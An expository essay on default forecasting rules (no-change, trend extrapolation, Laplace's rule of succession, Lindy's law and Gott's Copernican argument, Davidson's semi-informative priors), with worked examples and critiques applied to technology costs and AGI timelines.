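# Ignorance Priors and Trend Extrapolation as Defaults in Technology Forecasting

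## What a default forecast is, and the rival candidates

Technology forecasting means estimating how cheap, capable or widespread a technology will be at a future date, or when a new one will appear. Governments and firms rely on it to choose which power stations to build or which research to fund. The best forecasts come from understanding the process. For example, an epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, how often patients recover and how many people are still susceptible can estimate roughly when an outbreak will level off. This is seldom possible for technologies, because each year's change in cost has its own mix of causes. A forecaster who can't separate those causes still needs an initial estimate.

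That number is the default forecast, the one a person makes before using any detailed knowledge of the case. It may rest on a few bare facts, such as how old a trend is or what a thing costs today. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Since then, this person has received only a yearly note on how many researchers there are, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that does virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Whatever this person should believe in 2021 is a default forecast. Knowledge of how the systems work then moves the number up or down.

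Defaults are also used to judge more elaborate forecasts. The standard example in the survey *Forecasting* (2020) is the stock market, where the great majority of professionals fail to beat the forecast that future prices will equal today's. Meteorologists likewise have to beat the forecast that tomorrow's weather will match today's. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* reports Morlidge's finding that half the forecasts in a group of businesses did no better than assuming no change. Yet this comparison is often skipped. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) criticizes machine-learning papers, some of them prizewinners, for testing new methods only against unsuitable benchmarks.

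The choice of default also determines who bears what Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls the burden of proof. His example is a founder who predicts that a start-up will be the next Google. Almost no start-ups become Google, so the founder has to explain what makes this one different. Similarly, anyone who predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years has to explain why, since college has lasted for centuries. But Karnofsky finds that one claim can have several plausible starting points. This century is very unlikely to be the most important if we count all the centuries of human existence, but an AI breakthrough in the coming decades looks much less strange if we count only the few decades of work on AI.

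### Four candidates

The default that looks most cautious is to spread probability evenly. A forecaster who knows only that an invention will come in the next hundred years might give each year a 1% chance. Statisticians call a distribution meant to express having no relevant information an ignorance prior. It is hard to decide what to spread the probability over. Pierre-Simon Laplace spread it over the unknown chance of success on each trial, which leads to his rule of succession: after n failures and no success, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n+2). After ten failures, the chance is 1/12, or about 8%.

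Another candidate uses a thing's current age to forecast how long it will last. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, opens by asking which of two books will go out of print first, one in print for three years or one in print for three hundred. Most people pick the younger. The persistence rule, or Lindy's law, quantifies that intuition by giving a thing of age a an even chance of lasting at least another a. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the law after an anecdote about comedians' careers, stated it in terms of average remaining life instead. Ord shows that the two versions cannot both hold, and they give different probabilities. From here on, "persistence rule" means the even-odds version, in which the chance of reaching a total age t is the present age divided by t. For example, something ten years old has a one-in-three chance of reaching thirty.

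The no-change forecast repeats the latest value. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a quantity moves by random steps that average zero, with no other pattern, this is the theoretically best forecast, and any method that seems to do better does so by luck. They note that forecasters also call it the "persistence model". That name invites confusion with Lindy's law, which concerns how long something lasts rather than the value of a quantity.

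Trend extrapolation carries the past average rate of change forward. Its best-known form is Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers have since generalised it to the claim that the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, which fits some technologies but not others. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) contrast solar modules, which had become about 10% cheaper a year since 1980, with coal, which after inflation cost about what it did in 1890. A forecaster in 1980 who assumed no change would have predicted the cost of coal well but the cost of solar modules very badly.

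### Level, duration and event

Arguments about technological trends often mix up questions such as what level a trend will reach in 2030, whether it will eventually stop rising, and when a particular invention will arrive. These questions need different default forecasts.

| Question | Example | Defaults that give an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Level: where will the quantity stand on a given date? | What will a solar module cost in 2035? | No change; trend extrapolation |
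| Duration: how long will the trend run? | For how many more years will the cost keep falling at its present rate? | Persistence rule; Laplace's rule, with each year as a trial |
| Event: when will a one-off thing happen? | When will someone build AGI? | Equal probability for each year; Laplace's rule; persistence rule, applied to the time that has passed without it |

Trend extrapolation predicts a level only by assuming that the trend will last until the forecast date. Farmer and Lafond imagine a sceptic asking, "How do we know that the historical trend will continue?" The persistence rule addresses that question, but it doesn't predict what happens after the trend ends, when the quantity may go flat, reverse, or change faster than before.

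Scott Alexander's 2026 blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, applies Lindy's law to AI. He illustrates the law with a walker who passes a geyser. If its sign reads "last erupted 100,000 years ago", the walker should not expect an eruption within the hour, but if it reads "10 minutes ago", one is quite likely. By the same reasoning, a steady trend in AI that dates from about 2019 and whose causes nobody fully understands should run for about another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two. Alexander words the law as a statement about averages, but his 22% comes from the even-odds version (1 − 7/9). Mandelbrot's version would give about 40% (1 − 49/81). Anyone who attaches a probability to Lindy's law is choosing between these versions, perhaps without realizing it.

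Predicting when an event will happen from a trend line requires knowing the level at which the event occurs. The If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, draws this distinction in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*. Extending a steady line for another year or two often works reasonably well, but people usually want to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a given level, and the chart doesn't show that. Someone can therefore accept an extrapolation completely and still have no date for AGI.

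### Measuring a forecast

Technologies tend to improve by percentages, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage changes cover equal distances. A cost that goes from 100 to 90 to 81 falls by 10 and then by 9, but its natural logarithm falls by 0.105 both times, so a steady percentage decline appears as a straight line.

Farmer and Lafond describe each technology's cost trend with two numbers. Drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, and volatility is the standard deviation of those yearly changes. Three yearly changes of −0.15, −0.05 and −0.10 have a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.05. A no-change forecast is a trend extrapolation with the drift set to zero, so the choice between the two depends on whether past drift carries any information about the future.

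Forecast errors should also be measured in proportion to cost, because missing by five dollars is trivial for a machine that costs a thousand and serious for a part that costs six. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) therefore score forecasts by the logarithm of the predicted cost minus the logarithm of the actual cost. Predicting 30 when the actual cost is 10 gives an error of 1.10 in natural logarithms, and predicting 10 when it is 30 gives −1.10, so being three times too high counts the same as being three times too low.

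To collect many such errors without waiting decades, researchers use hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date, using only the data up to that date. For example, if a technology cost 50 in 2005, a rule might predict a cost of 30 for 2010. If the actual cost in 2010 was 33, the logarithmic error is about −0.10. Moving the starting date forward a year at a time yields many tests from one series. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a careless researcher can let information from later years leak into the model that is supposed to predict them.

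A forecast that gives probabilities also has to be calibrated, meaning that the probabilities match how often the events happen. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) uses the everyday definition for single events: of a hundred events that a forecaster rates at 10%, about ten should occur. For ranges, according to *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024), an 80% interval should contain about 80% of the outcomes over time. The range should also be sharp, meaning as narrow as calibration permits.

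Calibration alone is a weak reason to adopt a forecasting rule, as an example from Ord shows. Suppose someone estimates, for every person in every year of life, that the years remaining will equal the years already lived. Exactly half of those estimates will be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of human lifespans. Yet the rule is absurd as a guide to any particular person, since it predicts another five years for a child of five and another eighty for a woman of eighty. Ord accepts the persistence rule as a good first estimate when age is nearly the only thing known, but a life table is much more accurate.

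### One invented case

A component cost 100 ten years ago and has become 10% cheaper every year since, so it now costs 34.9. What will it cost in ten years?

The no-change forecast is 34.9. Trend extrapolation multiplies that by 0.9 ten more times, which gives 12.2. The forecasts differ by a factor of nearly three, or 1.05 in natural logarithms, although both use the same ten years of data. An ignorance prior on the cost itself is harder to specify. Assigning equal probability to every cost between zero and 34.9 gives a median of 17.4, but the data don't rule out a rise, and a wider range would change the median.

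The persistence rule applies only to how long the fall will last. The fall has lasted ten years, so the rule gives it an even chance of lasting at least ten more and a one-in-three chance of lasting at least twenty more. The chance that it ends within the next year is 1 − 10/11, about 9%. Laplace's rule, which here counts ten years without an end as ten failures, gives 1/12, about 8%.

Combining the two kinds of answer takes an extra assumption. Suppose the cost either keeps falling at 10% a year or stops falling and stays flat. If it stops after exactly five years, it will settle at 20.6, and the no-change and trend forecasts will have the same logarithmic error, 0.53, in opposite directions. Trend extrapolation is more accurate only if the fall lasts longer than that. Under the persistence rule, the chance that the fall lasts at least five more years is 10/15. So a forecaster who believes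 the rule and believes that trends end by going flat should expect trend extrapolation to beat no change two times in three. The odds are worse if trends often end in reversals and better if they sometimes speed up.

Real costs are also more volatile than this one. With a volatility of 0.10, yearly shocks would add up over ten years to a standard deviation of about 0.32 (0.10 times the square root of ten). Even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would typically miss by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction.

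### What kinds of evidence there are

Arithmetic like this can show what follows from an assumption, but not whether the assumption holds for solar modules or AI. Mathematical proofs have the same limit. Ord's result about lifespans is certain, but it doesn't help decide whether a given trend resembles a book in print or an ageing body.

Hindcasts show how large a rule's errors would have been on real records, and so how wide a range a forecaster should put around the next prediction. Their weakness is that the results depend on which records are tested. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it leaves open how a forecaster should treat a technology before knowing which group it belongs to.

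A contest tests several forecasting rules on the same data. Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for falling costs on 62 technologies. Contests are good at exposing complicated rules that fit past data but fail to predict the future, though the winning rule may still forecast poorly.

Expert forecasts can be scored against what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. This test has an advantage over a hindcast because the forecasters could not have known the outcome. But 18 months in one field is close to a single observation, since whatever sped up AI made all the low forecasts wrong together.

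Current AI trends bear most directly on this dispute, and they are the hardest to interpret. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Extrapolating either series may be sound, but a forecaster first has to decide which one is the quantity to forecast.

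## What follows from ignorance alone

Laplace's rule, the persistence rule and the rule that gives each year equal probability need almost no data. Each can be derived in a few steps from a premise about what an ignorant person should believe. The derivations are valid, so the dispute is about the premises.

### Equal probability, but of what?

The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference in 1921. It holds that a person with no reason to expect one possibility more than another should give them equal probabilities. This works for dice but fails when there are several ways to list the possibilities. The philosopher Norton illustrates the problem in *Problems for Probability* with an example from Keynes. If nobody has seen a book's cover, there is no more reason to expect red than not-red, so red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, so do black and blue,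 and the three probabilities add up to more than one.

Spreading the probability evenly over the finest possible list of colours does not fix the problem, because colours form a continuous range that physicists measure by either wavelength or frequency, and the two measures give different probabilities. The band from 400 to 500 nanometres is the same as the band from 600 to 750 terahertz, and the band from 600 to 700 nanometres is roughly 430 to 500 terahertz. The two bands are equally likely if each nanometre gets equal probability, but the first is more than twice as likely as the second if each terahertz does.

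Technology forecasters face the same choice between a quantity and its logarithm. Suppose we know only that a future component will cost between $1 and $100. Spreading probability evenly over the price gives a 9% chance that it costs less than $10. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the price gives 50%, because $1 to $10 is the same tenfold step as $10 to $100.

The choice of end points matters too. If an invention is certain to arrive between 2027 and 2100, and each of those 74 years is equally likely, each decade has a 13.5% chance. Moving the last possible year to 2200 cuts that to 5.7%, though nobody has learned anything about the invention. An even spread also makes the invention look more likely to arrive next year each time it fails to arrive. With 2100 as the last year, the chance for 2027 is 1/74, or about 1.4%. If the invention still hasn't arrived by the start of 2090, the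 remaining eleven years share all the probability, and the chance for 2090 is 9%. This pattern is reasonable for a bus that is running late, but not for an invention that people keep failing to produce.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to remove the ambiguity by asking which beliefs should stay the same when someone describes the problem differently. A person who has no idea how long something lasts should hold the same distribution whether the clock counts minutes or seconds. The only kind of distribution that meets this condition has a density proportional to 1/T, where T is the duration, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of T. Statisticians call it the Jeffreys prior, after Harold Jeffreys. It also settles the conflict over colours, because a distribution that is uniform over the logarithm of wavelength is also uniform over the logarithm of frequency.

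Jaynes's test is plausible, but Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, doubts that it follows from ignorance. The person counting in minutes and the person counting in seconds both know that one set of numbers is sixty times the other, so their situations are not exactly alike. The method also breaks down when the probabilities must stay the same under too many relabellings. For a quantity known only to lie between 0 and 1, Norton constructs a family of relabellings that leave the problem exactly as it was and proves that no probability distribution stays the same under all of them. Jaynes had conceded in 1973 that a problem might leave so much open that no solution could meet every requirement, but Norton points out that the concession is missing from Jaynes's final book.

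Norton concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. Someone who knows nothing about a book's color has the same degree of belief in "red", in "red or black" and in "not red", and probabilities can't behave that way because they have to add up. In a later paper, Norton adds that a thinly spread probability looks just like evidence against each possibility. For example, two forecasters may both give 2050 a 0.6% chance, one because there are 174 candidate years and the other because of good reasons to think 2050 unlikely.

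The usual reply is that a government deciding whether to build a power station has to weigh outcomes, and Norton's single value for ignorance gives it no way to do that. A forecaster can still take the objection into account by reporting the range that several defensible priors produce. For the invention above, that range is at least 5.7% to 13.5% per decade.

### Learning from failure

Under Laplace's rule, unlike the even spread over years, each failure makes success on the next trial look less likely. Laplace imagined an urn with an unknown share p of black balls, where every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any draws. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and a black ball counts as a success.

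For a given p, the chance of n white balls in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/(n+1). The chance of n + k white balls in a row is likewise 1/(n+k+1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance of k more failures after n failures:

(n+1)/(n+k+1)

With k = 1 this is (n+1)/(n+2), so the chance of success on the next draw is 1/(n+2). If each draw is a year, then after ten years without success, the chance of another ten without success is 11/21, or 52%.

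The derivation assumes that the yearly chance of success is constant, and each failure is evidence that this chance is small. Ord compares it to watching a radioactive particle of unknown type. The particle's chance of decaying in the next minute never changes, but the longer it survives, the more likely it is to be a long-lived type, and the longer an observer should expect it to last.

The rule is at its worst when there is no record (n = 0), because it then gives success on the first trial a probability of 1/2, whatever the task. Its early forecasts also depend heavily on what counts as a trial. If each year is a trial, the chance of success within the first ten years is 10/11, or 91%, but if each decade is a trial, it is only 50%. This is one reason Davidson's report on AGI starts from a much lower first-trial chance. A long record nearly removes the dependence on trial length. After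 seventy years of failure, the chance of success in the next decade is 12.3% with yearly trials and 11.1% with ten-year trials.

### A random moment in a thing's life

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula from a different premise. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no reason to think that his visit came at a special point in the Wall's history, so he assumed a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half. If a quarter of that history had passed, the Wall had 24 years left. If three quarters had passed, it had two years and eight months left. The Wall came down 20 years later, within that range. Gott published the method in *Nature* in 1993 and called its premise the Copernican principle, after the discovery that the Earth has no special place in the universe.

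Let a be the thing's present age and T its total lifetime. If now is a random moment in that lifetime, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing outlasts a further time t only if T is at least a + t, which means that a/T is no more than a/(a+t). The probability of this is:

a/(a+t)

This is the persistence rule. By the same reasoning, there is a 95% chance that the fraction lies between 1/40 and 39/40, so the remaining life is between a/39 and 39a. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) applies this interval to our species. Taking its age as 200,000 years, he gets a future of between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years.

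Gott also derives the rule from the Jeffreys prior, using a problem that Jeffreys posed. A traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town, sees that the first tram to come along is number 100, and wants to estimate how many trams the town has. The prior for a total of n trams is proportional to 1/n. The chance of seeing tram 100 is zero if n is below 100 and 1/n otherwise. Multiplying the two gives a distribution proportional to 1/n² from 100 upwards, so there is an even chance of 200 trams or more and a 10% chance of 1,000 or more. With durations in place of trams, the chance of outlasting a further t is again a/(a+t).

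Laplace's formula for the chance of k more failures is the persistence rule applied to a record one year longer. The extra year makes little difference to a long record. After seventy years without success, the chance of success within the next ten is 12.3% under Laplace's rule and 12.5% under the persistence rule. But after only one year without success, the chance of a second such year is two in three under Laplace's rule and one in two under the persistence rule.

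### What a known age adds

The physicist Carlton Caves looks for the flaw in Gott's reasoning in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), and begins by trying the rule on cases where the answer is known. The rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In another case, a prisoner knows that gas will fill the cell thirty minutes after a timer starts, and sees that twenty have passed. The rule gives a two-in-three chance that at least ten minutes remain, although the prisoner knows that exactly ten do.

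Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's premise holds for someone who finds a thing in progress and does not know its age, since half of all such things are in the first half of their lives. But learning the age only rules out total lifetimes shorter than that age. The remaining lifetimes keep the relative probabilities they had before, so the forecast comes entirely from earlier beliefs about how long such things last.

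Gott's calculation with the Jeffreys prior reaches a different answer because it omits one effect of lifetime, T. It includes a factor of 1/T because a long-lived thing is less likely to be at any particular age when someone comes across it. But a long-lived thing is also more likely to be in progress at all, which contributes a factor of T and cancels the first. Caves finds that the persistence rule then requires a prior proportional to 1/T² instead of 1/T.

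Gott replies that the factors cancel for a forecaster who has data on typical lifetimes, but not for one who has no idea what is typical. He applies the Jeffreys prior to the unknown typical lifetime, includes the factor of T, and still arrives at 1/T for a thing known to be in progress. The mathematics is not really in dispute, since Caves notes that the persistence rule follows if 1/T describes the lifetimes of things already known to be in progress. If 1/T describes lifetimes before anyone has looked, ruling out the short ones leaves a distribution with an infinite total, and no forecast follows. Whether the rule holds therefore depends on the stage at which the forecaster counts as ignorant, which the idea of ignorance doesn't settle.

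In practice Caves and Gott are closer than their exchange suggests. Caves accepts the rule as the best bet when the forecaster can't identify any time scale, such as a human lifespan or the length of a political term. Gott accepts that estimates from data on similar cases can be more precise. Even a rough time scale makes a large difference. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it an even chance of lasting at least another 123 years. Caves calculates that if established journals close at a constant rate, with an average remaining life of sixty years, the chance is 13%. If the closure rate falls with age, but more slowly than the rule implies, the chance is about 30%.

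Caves's baseball example is closer to AGI, because it concerns an event that keeps failing to happen. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won the World Series for a century, and by Caves's count the rule gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without a title. If each of the thirty clubs has an equal chance every year, the probability of that is 3.5%. Knowing roughly how hard each attempt is improves the estimate, but nobody knows that for AGI.

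The rule also requires the moment of observation to be random. Gott would not use it at a wedding, because guests come to see a marriage begin. He also declined a bet that Caves offered on six elderly dogs, saying that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random and not to the oldest in the group. None of the six lived to twice its age at the time. The same condition makes the rule hard to apply to AI, because people began asking how long rapid progress would last only because the progress was striking. The rule predicts too short a future if they tend to ask early in a trend's life, as with weddings, and too long a one if they tend to ask near the peak.

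### Median, mean and the shape of the tail

The phrase "on average" in Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten can't be right for the even-odds version, in which the present age is the median remaining life and the mean is infinite. A seven-year-old trend, for example, has an expected 19 more years within the next century, 35 within the next thousand years, and 51 within the next ten thousand. This total grows without limit because the chance that the trend is still running falls slowly, which leaves a small chance of enormous lifetimes.

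The even-odds version belongs to the family of Pareto distributions, in which the chance that something of age a lasts a further t is a/(a+t) raised to a power α. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, connects the law to this family and calls things that follow it "anti-aging" because their expected remaining life grows with age. Ord credits Eliazar with proving that if the average remaining life is always the same multiple of age, lifetimes must follow a Pareto distribution with α above 1. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, reaches the same family from the same assumption. The persistence rule has an α of exactly 1, so no version stated in averages can reproduce it.

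Here is what α does to a trend that has lasted seven years:

| α | Where it comes from | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Robustness that drifts at random until it falls below a threshold | 21 years | Infinite | 12% |
| 1 | Gott's argument; close to Laplace's rule | 7 years | Infinite | 22% |
| 2 | Mandelbrot's version, with average remaining life equal to age | 2.9 years | 7 years | 40% |

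The writer Nassim Taleb proposed the mechanism in the top row and popularized the idea that old things last because shocks strengthen them. Ord shows that strengthening is only one possible cause. If each thing has a constant chance of ending, and those chances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, then fragile things disappear early and the survivors look increasingly durable, although none of them has changed. *The Median Residual Lifetime* describes a closely related mixture, in which the median remaining life rises linearly with age, and applies it to the length of strikes.

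Ord also finds that the pattern survives even if each thing grows more likely to fail as it ages, provided that the failure rate rises no faster than a power of time and its overall size is uncertain. The pattern disappears when the failure rate rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life. It also fades if the failure rate can't fall below some minimum. Suppose wars, recessions and similar shocks end any technological trend at a rate of at least 2% a year, and the forecaster knows nothing else. A seven-year-old trend then has a 43% chance of lasting seven more years, close to even odds, but a seventy-year-old trend has only a 12% chance of lasting seventy more. So the persistence rule is safer for young trends over short periods than for old ones over long periods.

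### Which process persists?

Nobody has built AGI in the seventy years since research began, so the rule gives a 10/80, or 12.5%, chance that someone will build it within the next ten. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* applies this reasoning to a record of about sixty years. Alexander dates AI's rapid progress from 2019, and the rule gave that progress an even chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. He acknowledges that this is odd and asks what a Pareto distribution even means in the case of AI.

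Both calculations use the rule correctly. The first suggests that AGI is probably decades away, and the second that rapid progress will probably continue into the 2030s. These can both be true if progress can continue for decades without producing AGI. But suppose seven more years of progress at the present rate would produce AGI. Then "progress lasts seven more years" and "there is no AGI in the next seven years" can't both happen, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The rule gives 50% to progress lasting and 91% to AGI not arriving, a total of 141%.

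The conflict doesn't depend on choosing seven years. Suppose N more years of progress at the present rate would be enough for AGI. The two probabilities are then 7/(7+N) and 70/(70+N), which add up to more than 100% whenever N is below about 22, the square root of 7 × 70. Anyone who thinks fewer years than that would be enough has to give up the persistence rule for at least one of the two processes.

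The rule doesn't determine which process to use, because both have a start date, both are still running, and 2026 is as much a random moment in one as in the other. As with the book cover, applying indifference to two descriptions of the same situation gives incompatible answers.

Knowledge about AI can break the tie. Progress in AI would end the absence of AGI, but the absence doesn't stop the progress, so there is reason to forecast the progress first. Using the seventy-year record also means counting 1966 and 2026 as equally good attempts, although 2026 had vastly more researchers and computing power. These are good reasons, but a forecaster who uses them is no longer reasoning from ignorance. A forecaster who gives priority to the trend also needs to know how far it has to go before it produces AGI, which can't be learned from the trend's age.

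A forecaster who has decided which kind of progress to forecast must also decide when it started. Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary date and notes that AI was already improving dramatically in 2017. Starting in 2017 lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 18%. Treating everything since 1956 as one trend lowers it to 3%. Counting only from 2024, when OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering, raises it to 50%.

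## Ignorance and persistence rules tested

The best-known test of the persistence rule is Gott's own. On 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared in *Nature*, he looked up the 44 plays and musicals listed in *The New Yorker* and called each theatre to ask when the show had opened. He gave each one a 95% interval for its remaining run, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. *How to Predict Everything*, a write-up of his method, reported that 36 shows had closed, all inside their intervals, and that the other eight were still within range. By 2016, according to an article quoted in the MetaFilter thread *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017), 42 had closed inside their intervals and two were still running.

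The score is perfect partly because the intervals are very wide. The blog Farnam Street calls the predictions broad. For a show that had been open for a week, the prediction would count as correct if the show closed any time between four hours and nine months later.

The intervals are also wide enough to fit a rival theory, that shows close at a constant rate whatever their age. If that were true, Gott's interval would still contain the closing date at least 95% of the time for any show whose age was between a tenth of and twice the average remaining run. We therefore can't tell from the 44 shows whether old shows really have longer left to run than young ones.

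A better test would count how many shows ran at least as long again as they already had. The persistence rule predicts that half of them would, or 22, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the closing rate is instead constant, and each show's age equals the average remaining run, the prediction is 37%, or about 16. This test would still be inconclusive with 44 shows, but with 400 the two predictions would be five standard deviations apart.

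### Regimes, fossils and dogs

In 2003 the philosopher Elliott Sober made the same complaint in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, using a coin as his example. Getting between 1 and 99 heads in a hundred tosses fits the theory that the coin is fair, but it fits almost any other theory too. The premise that we observe a thing at a random moment in its life has much more specific consequences. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old when Gott applied his method to it in 1969. If the premise holds for repressive regimes, one in forty of those that reach 50 should collapse within the next 1.3 years, and one in forty should last more than another 1,950 years. Sober guesses that far fewer would last that long. He has no count of regimes to prove it, but he is probably right.

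The biologist Leigh Van Valen found in 1973 that, within a given group of organisms, the chance that a genus or family dies out does not depend on how long it has existed. The persistence rule implies that older ones should be less likely to die out. Gott defends applying the rule to humanity by arguing that we know of only one human race. Sober replies that we know of a great many species.

Van Valen's finding is compatible with using a fossil family's age to predict its survival when the forecaster doesn't know which group the family belongs to. Families die out faster in some groups than in others, so one that has already lasted a long time probably belongs to a durable group. Ord described this kind of mixture of groups with different extinction rates. Once the forecaster identifies the group, the family's age doesn't improve the forecast.

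Whether the persistence rule works depends on how the chance of ending changes with age. The rule assumes that this chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to age, so a thing ten years old has a 9% chance of ending in the next year and a thing a hundred years old has a 1% chance. For Van Valen's fossil families, the chance of extinction stays constant with age within each group. For dogs, the chance of dying rises with age, which is why Caves could confidently offer his bet on them. The rule also fails for anything with a known expiry date, such as a patent.

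### A test that can't fail

The post *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests the rule on bathing machines, wooden carts in which swimmers changed on the beach. They lasted about 185 years, from 1735 or earlier to the early 1920s. A hypothetical forecaster assumes every year that the machines are halfway through their lifespan, and the estimate counts as correct if the implied total is within 25% of the true one. The forecaster is right only from 1805 to 1851, a quarter of the time, and the post concludes that the rule is usually wrong.

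But following any object from start to finish would give the same result, because doubling its age comes within 25% of its lifespan whenever it is between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through its life, which is a quarter of the time. The persistence rule also implies a 25% success rate, so the result neither supports nor undermines it. A real test has to compare many things of different ages on the same date, as Gott's could have done.

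None of these tests involves a technological trend. A show has a known opening date, but it is often unclear when a trend in cost or performance began. Testing whether old trends outlast young ones would require start and end dates for many trends, including short-lived ones that nobody thought worth charting.

### Why Davidson rejects plain Laplace

Nobody can score the AGI forecast from Laplace's rule until AGI arrives, but a forecaster can check whether the rule's assumptions would be sensible for similar projects, as Davidson does. He first applies the rule unmodified, counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt, for 64 failures. The rule then gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

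Davidson thinks Laplace's rule gives too high a probability of AGI because it starts from even odds of success in the first year, which implies a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and the excess optimism carries over into later forecasts. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet. Davidson also takes into account that such projects usually take a long time.

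His method keeps the logic of the rule but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. Laplace's formula works as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the record began. Davidson calls these virtual observations, and the first-trial probability is the share of them that are successes. If that probability is 1/N, the number of virtual successes is v, and there have been n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is:

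1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2 and v is 1. With one virtual success, the chance of success within the next k trials is:

k/(N − 1 + n + k)

Davidson's central value for N is 300, which gives a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036 (16/(299 + 64 + 16)). Laplace's rule gives a probability about five times as high.

### Choosing the inputs

The first-trial probability has the largest effect. With the other inputs unchanged, a value of 1/100 gives an 8.9% probability of AGI by 2036, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. Davidson chooses the first-trial probability by looking at four reference classes, or sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

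| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested first-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | 1/50 if optimistic, 1/300 if conservative, and above 1/3,000 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
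| Inventions that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Times to solution collected by the research group AI Impacts | About 1/170 | Least |

He puts the least trust in the reference class with the best data, because settling a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI. The most relevant class leaves out the fields that failed, so he uses a conservative estimate to try to correct for that. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

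The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failure lowers the estimate. If someone starts at 1/100 and then sees fifty years of failure, the estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success and to 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the larger drop excessive, because fifty failures in a row are not surprising when each attempt has a 1% chance. With ten virtual successes, a hundred failures lower the estimate only to 1/110, which he thinks is too little. He settles on a value between a half and one. The choice within that range makes little difference at a first-trial probability of 1/300, where the result for 2036 is 3.6% with a half and 4.2% with one.

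The start date determines how many failures to count. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then is a full trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to 0.22%. But people did much less in a year of ancient farming that could have led to AGI than they did in 1990. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counts as 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate stays near 3%. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives an estimate of 4.8%.

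When the first-trial probability is 1/300, the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence, because 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 must therefore have thought it extremely hard from the start, and can't base that view on the decades of failure.

### One forecast, two kinds of trial

All of this counts each year as one trial, although AI had far more researchers in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's alternative is to define a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He uses percentages because, in the economic model he borrows, progress gets harder as a field advances, so the same amount of research produces less and less progress.

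To convert one unit into the other, he needs a normal growth rate for research. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and he treats that rate as already built into his yearly estimate of 1/300. AI research grew by about 11% a year, measured by the number of peer-reviewed papers. In natural logarithms the two rates are 0.042 and 0.104, so one year of AI research contained as many trials as about 2.5 ordinary years.

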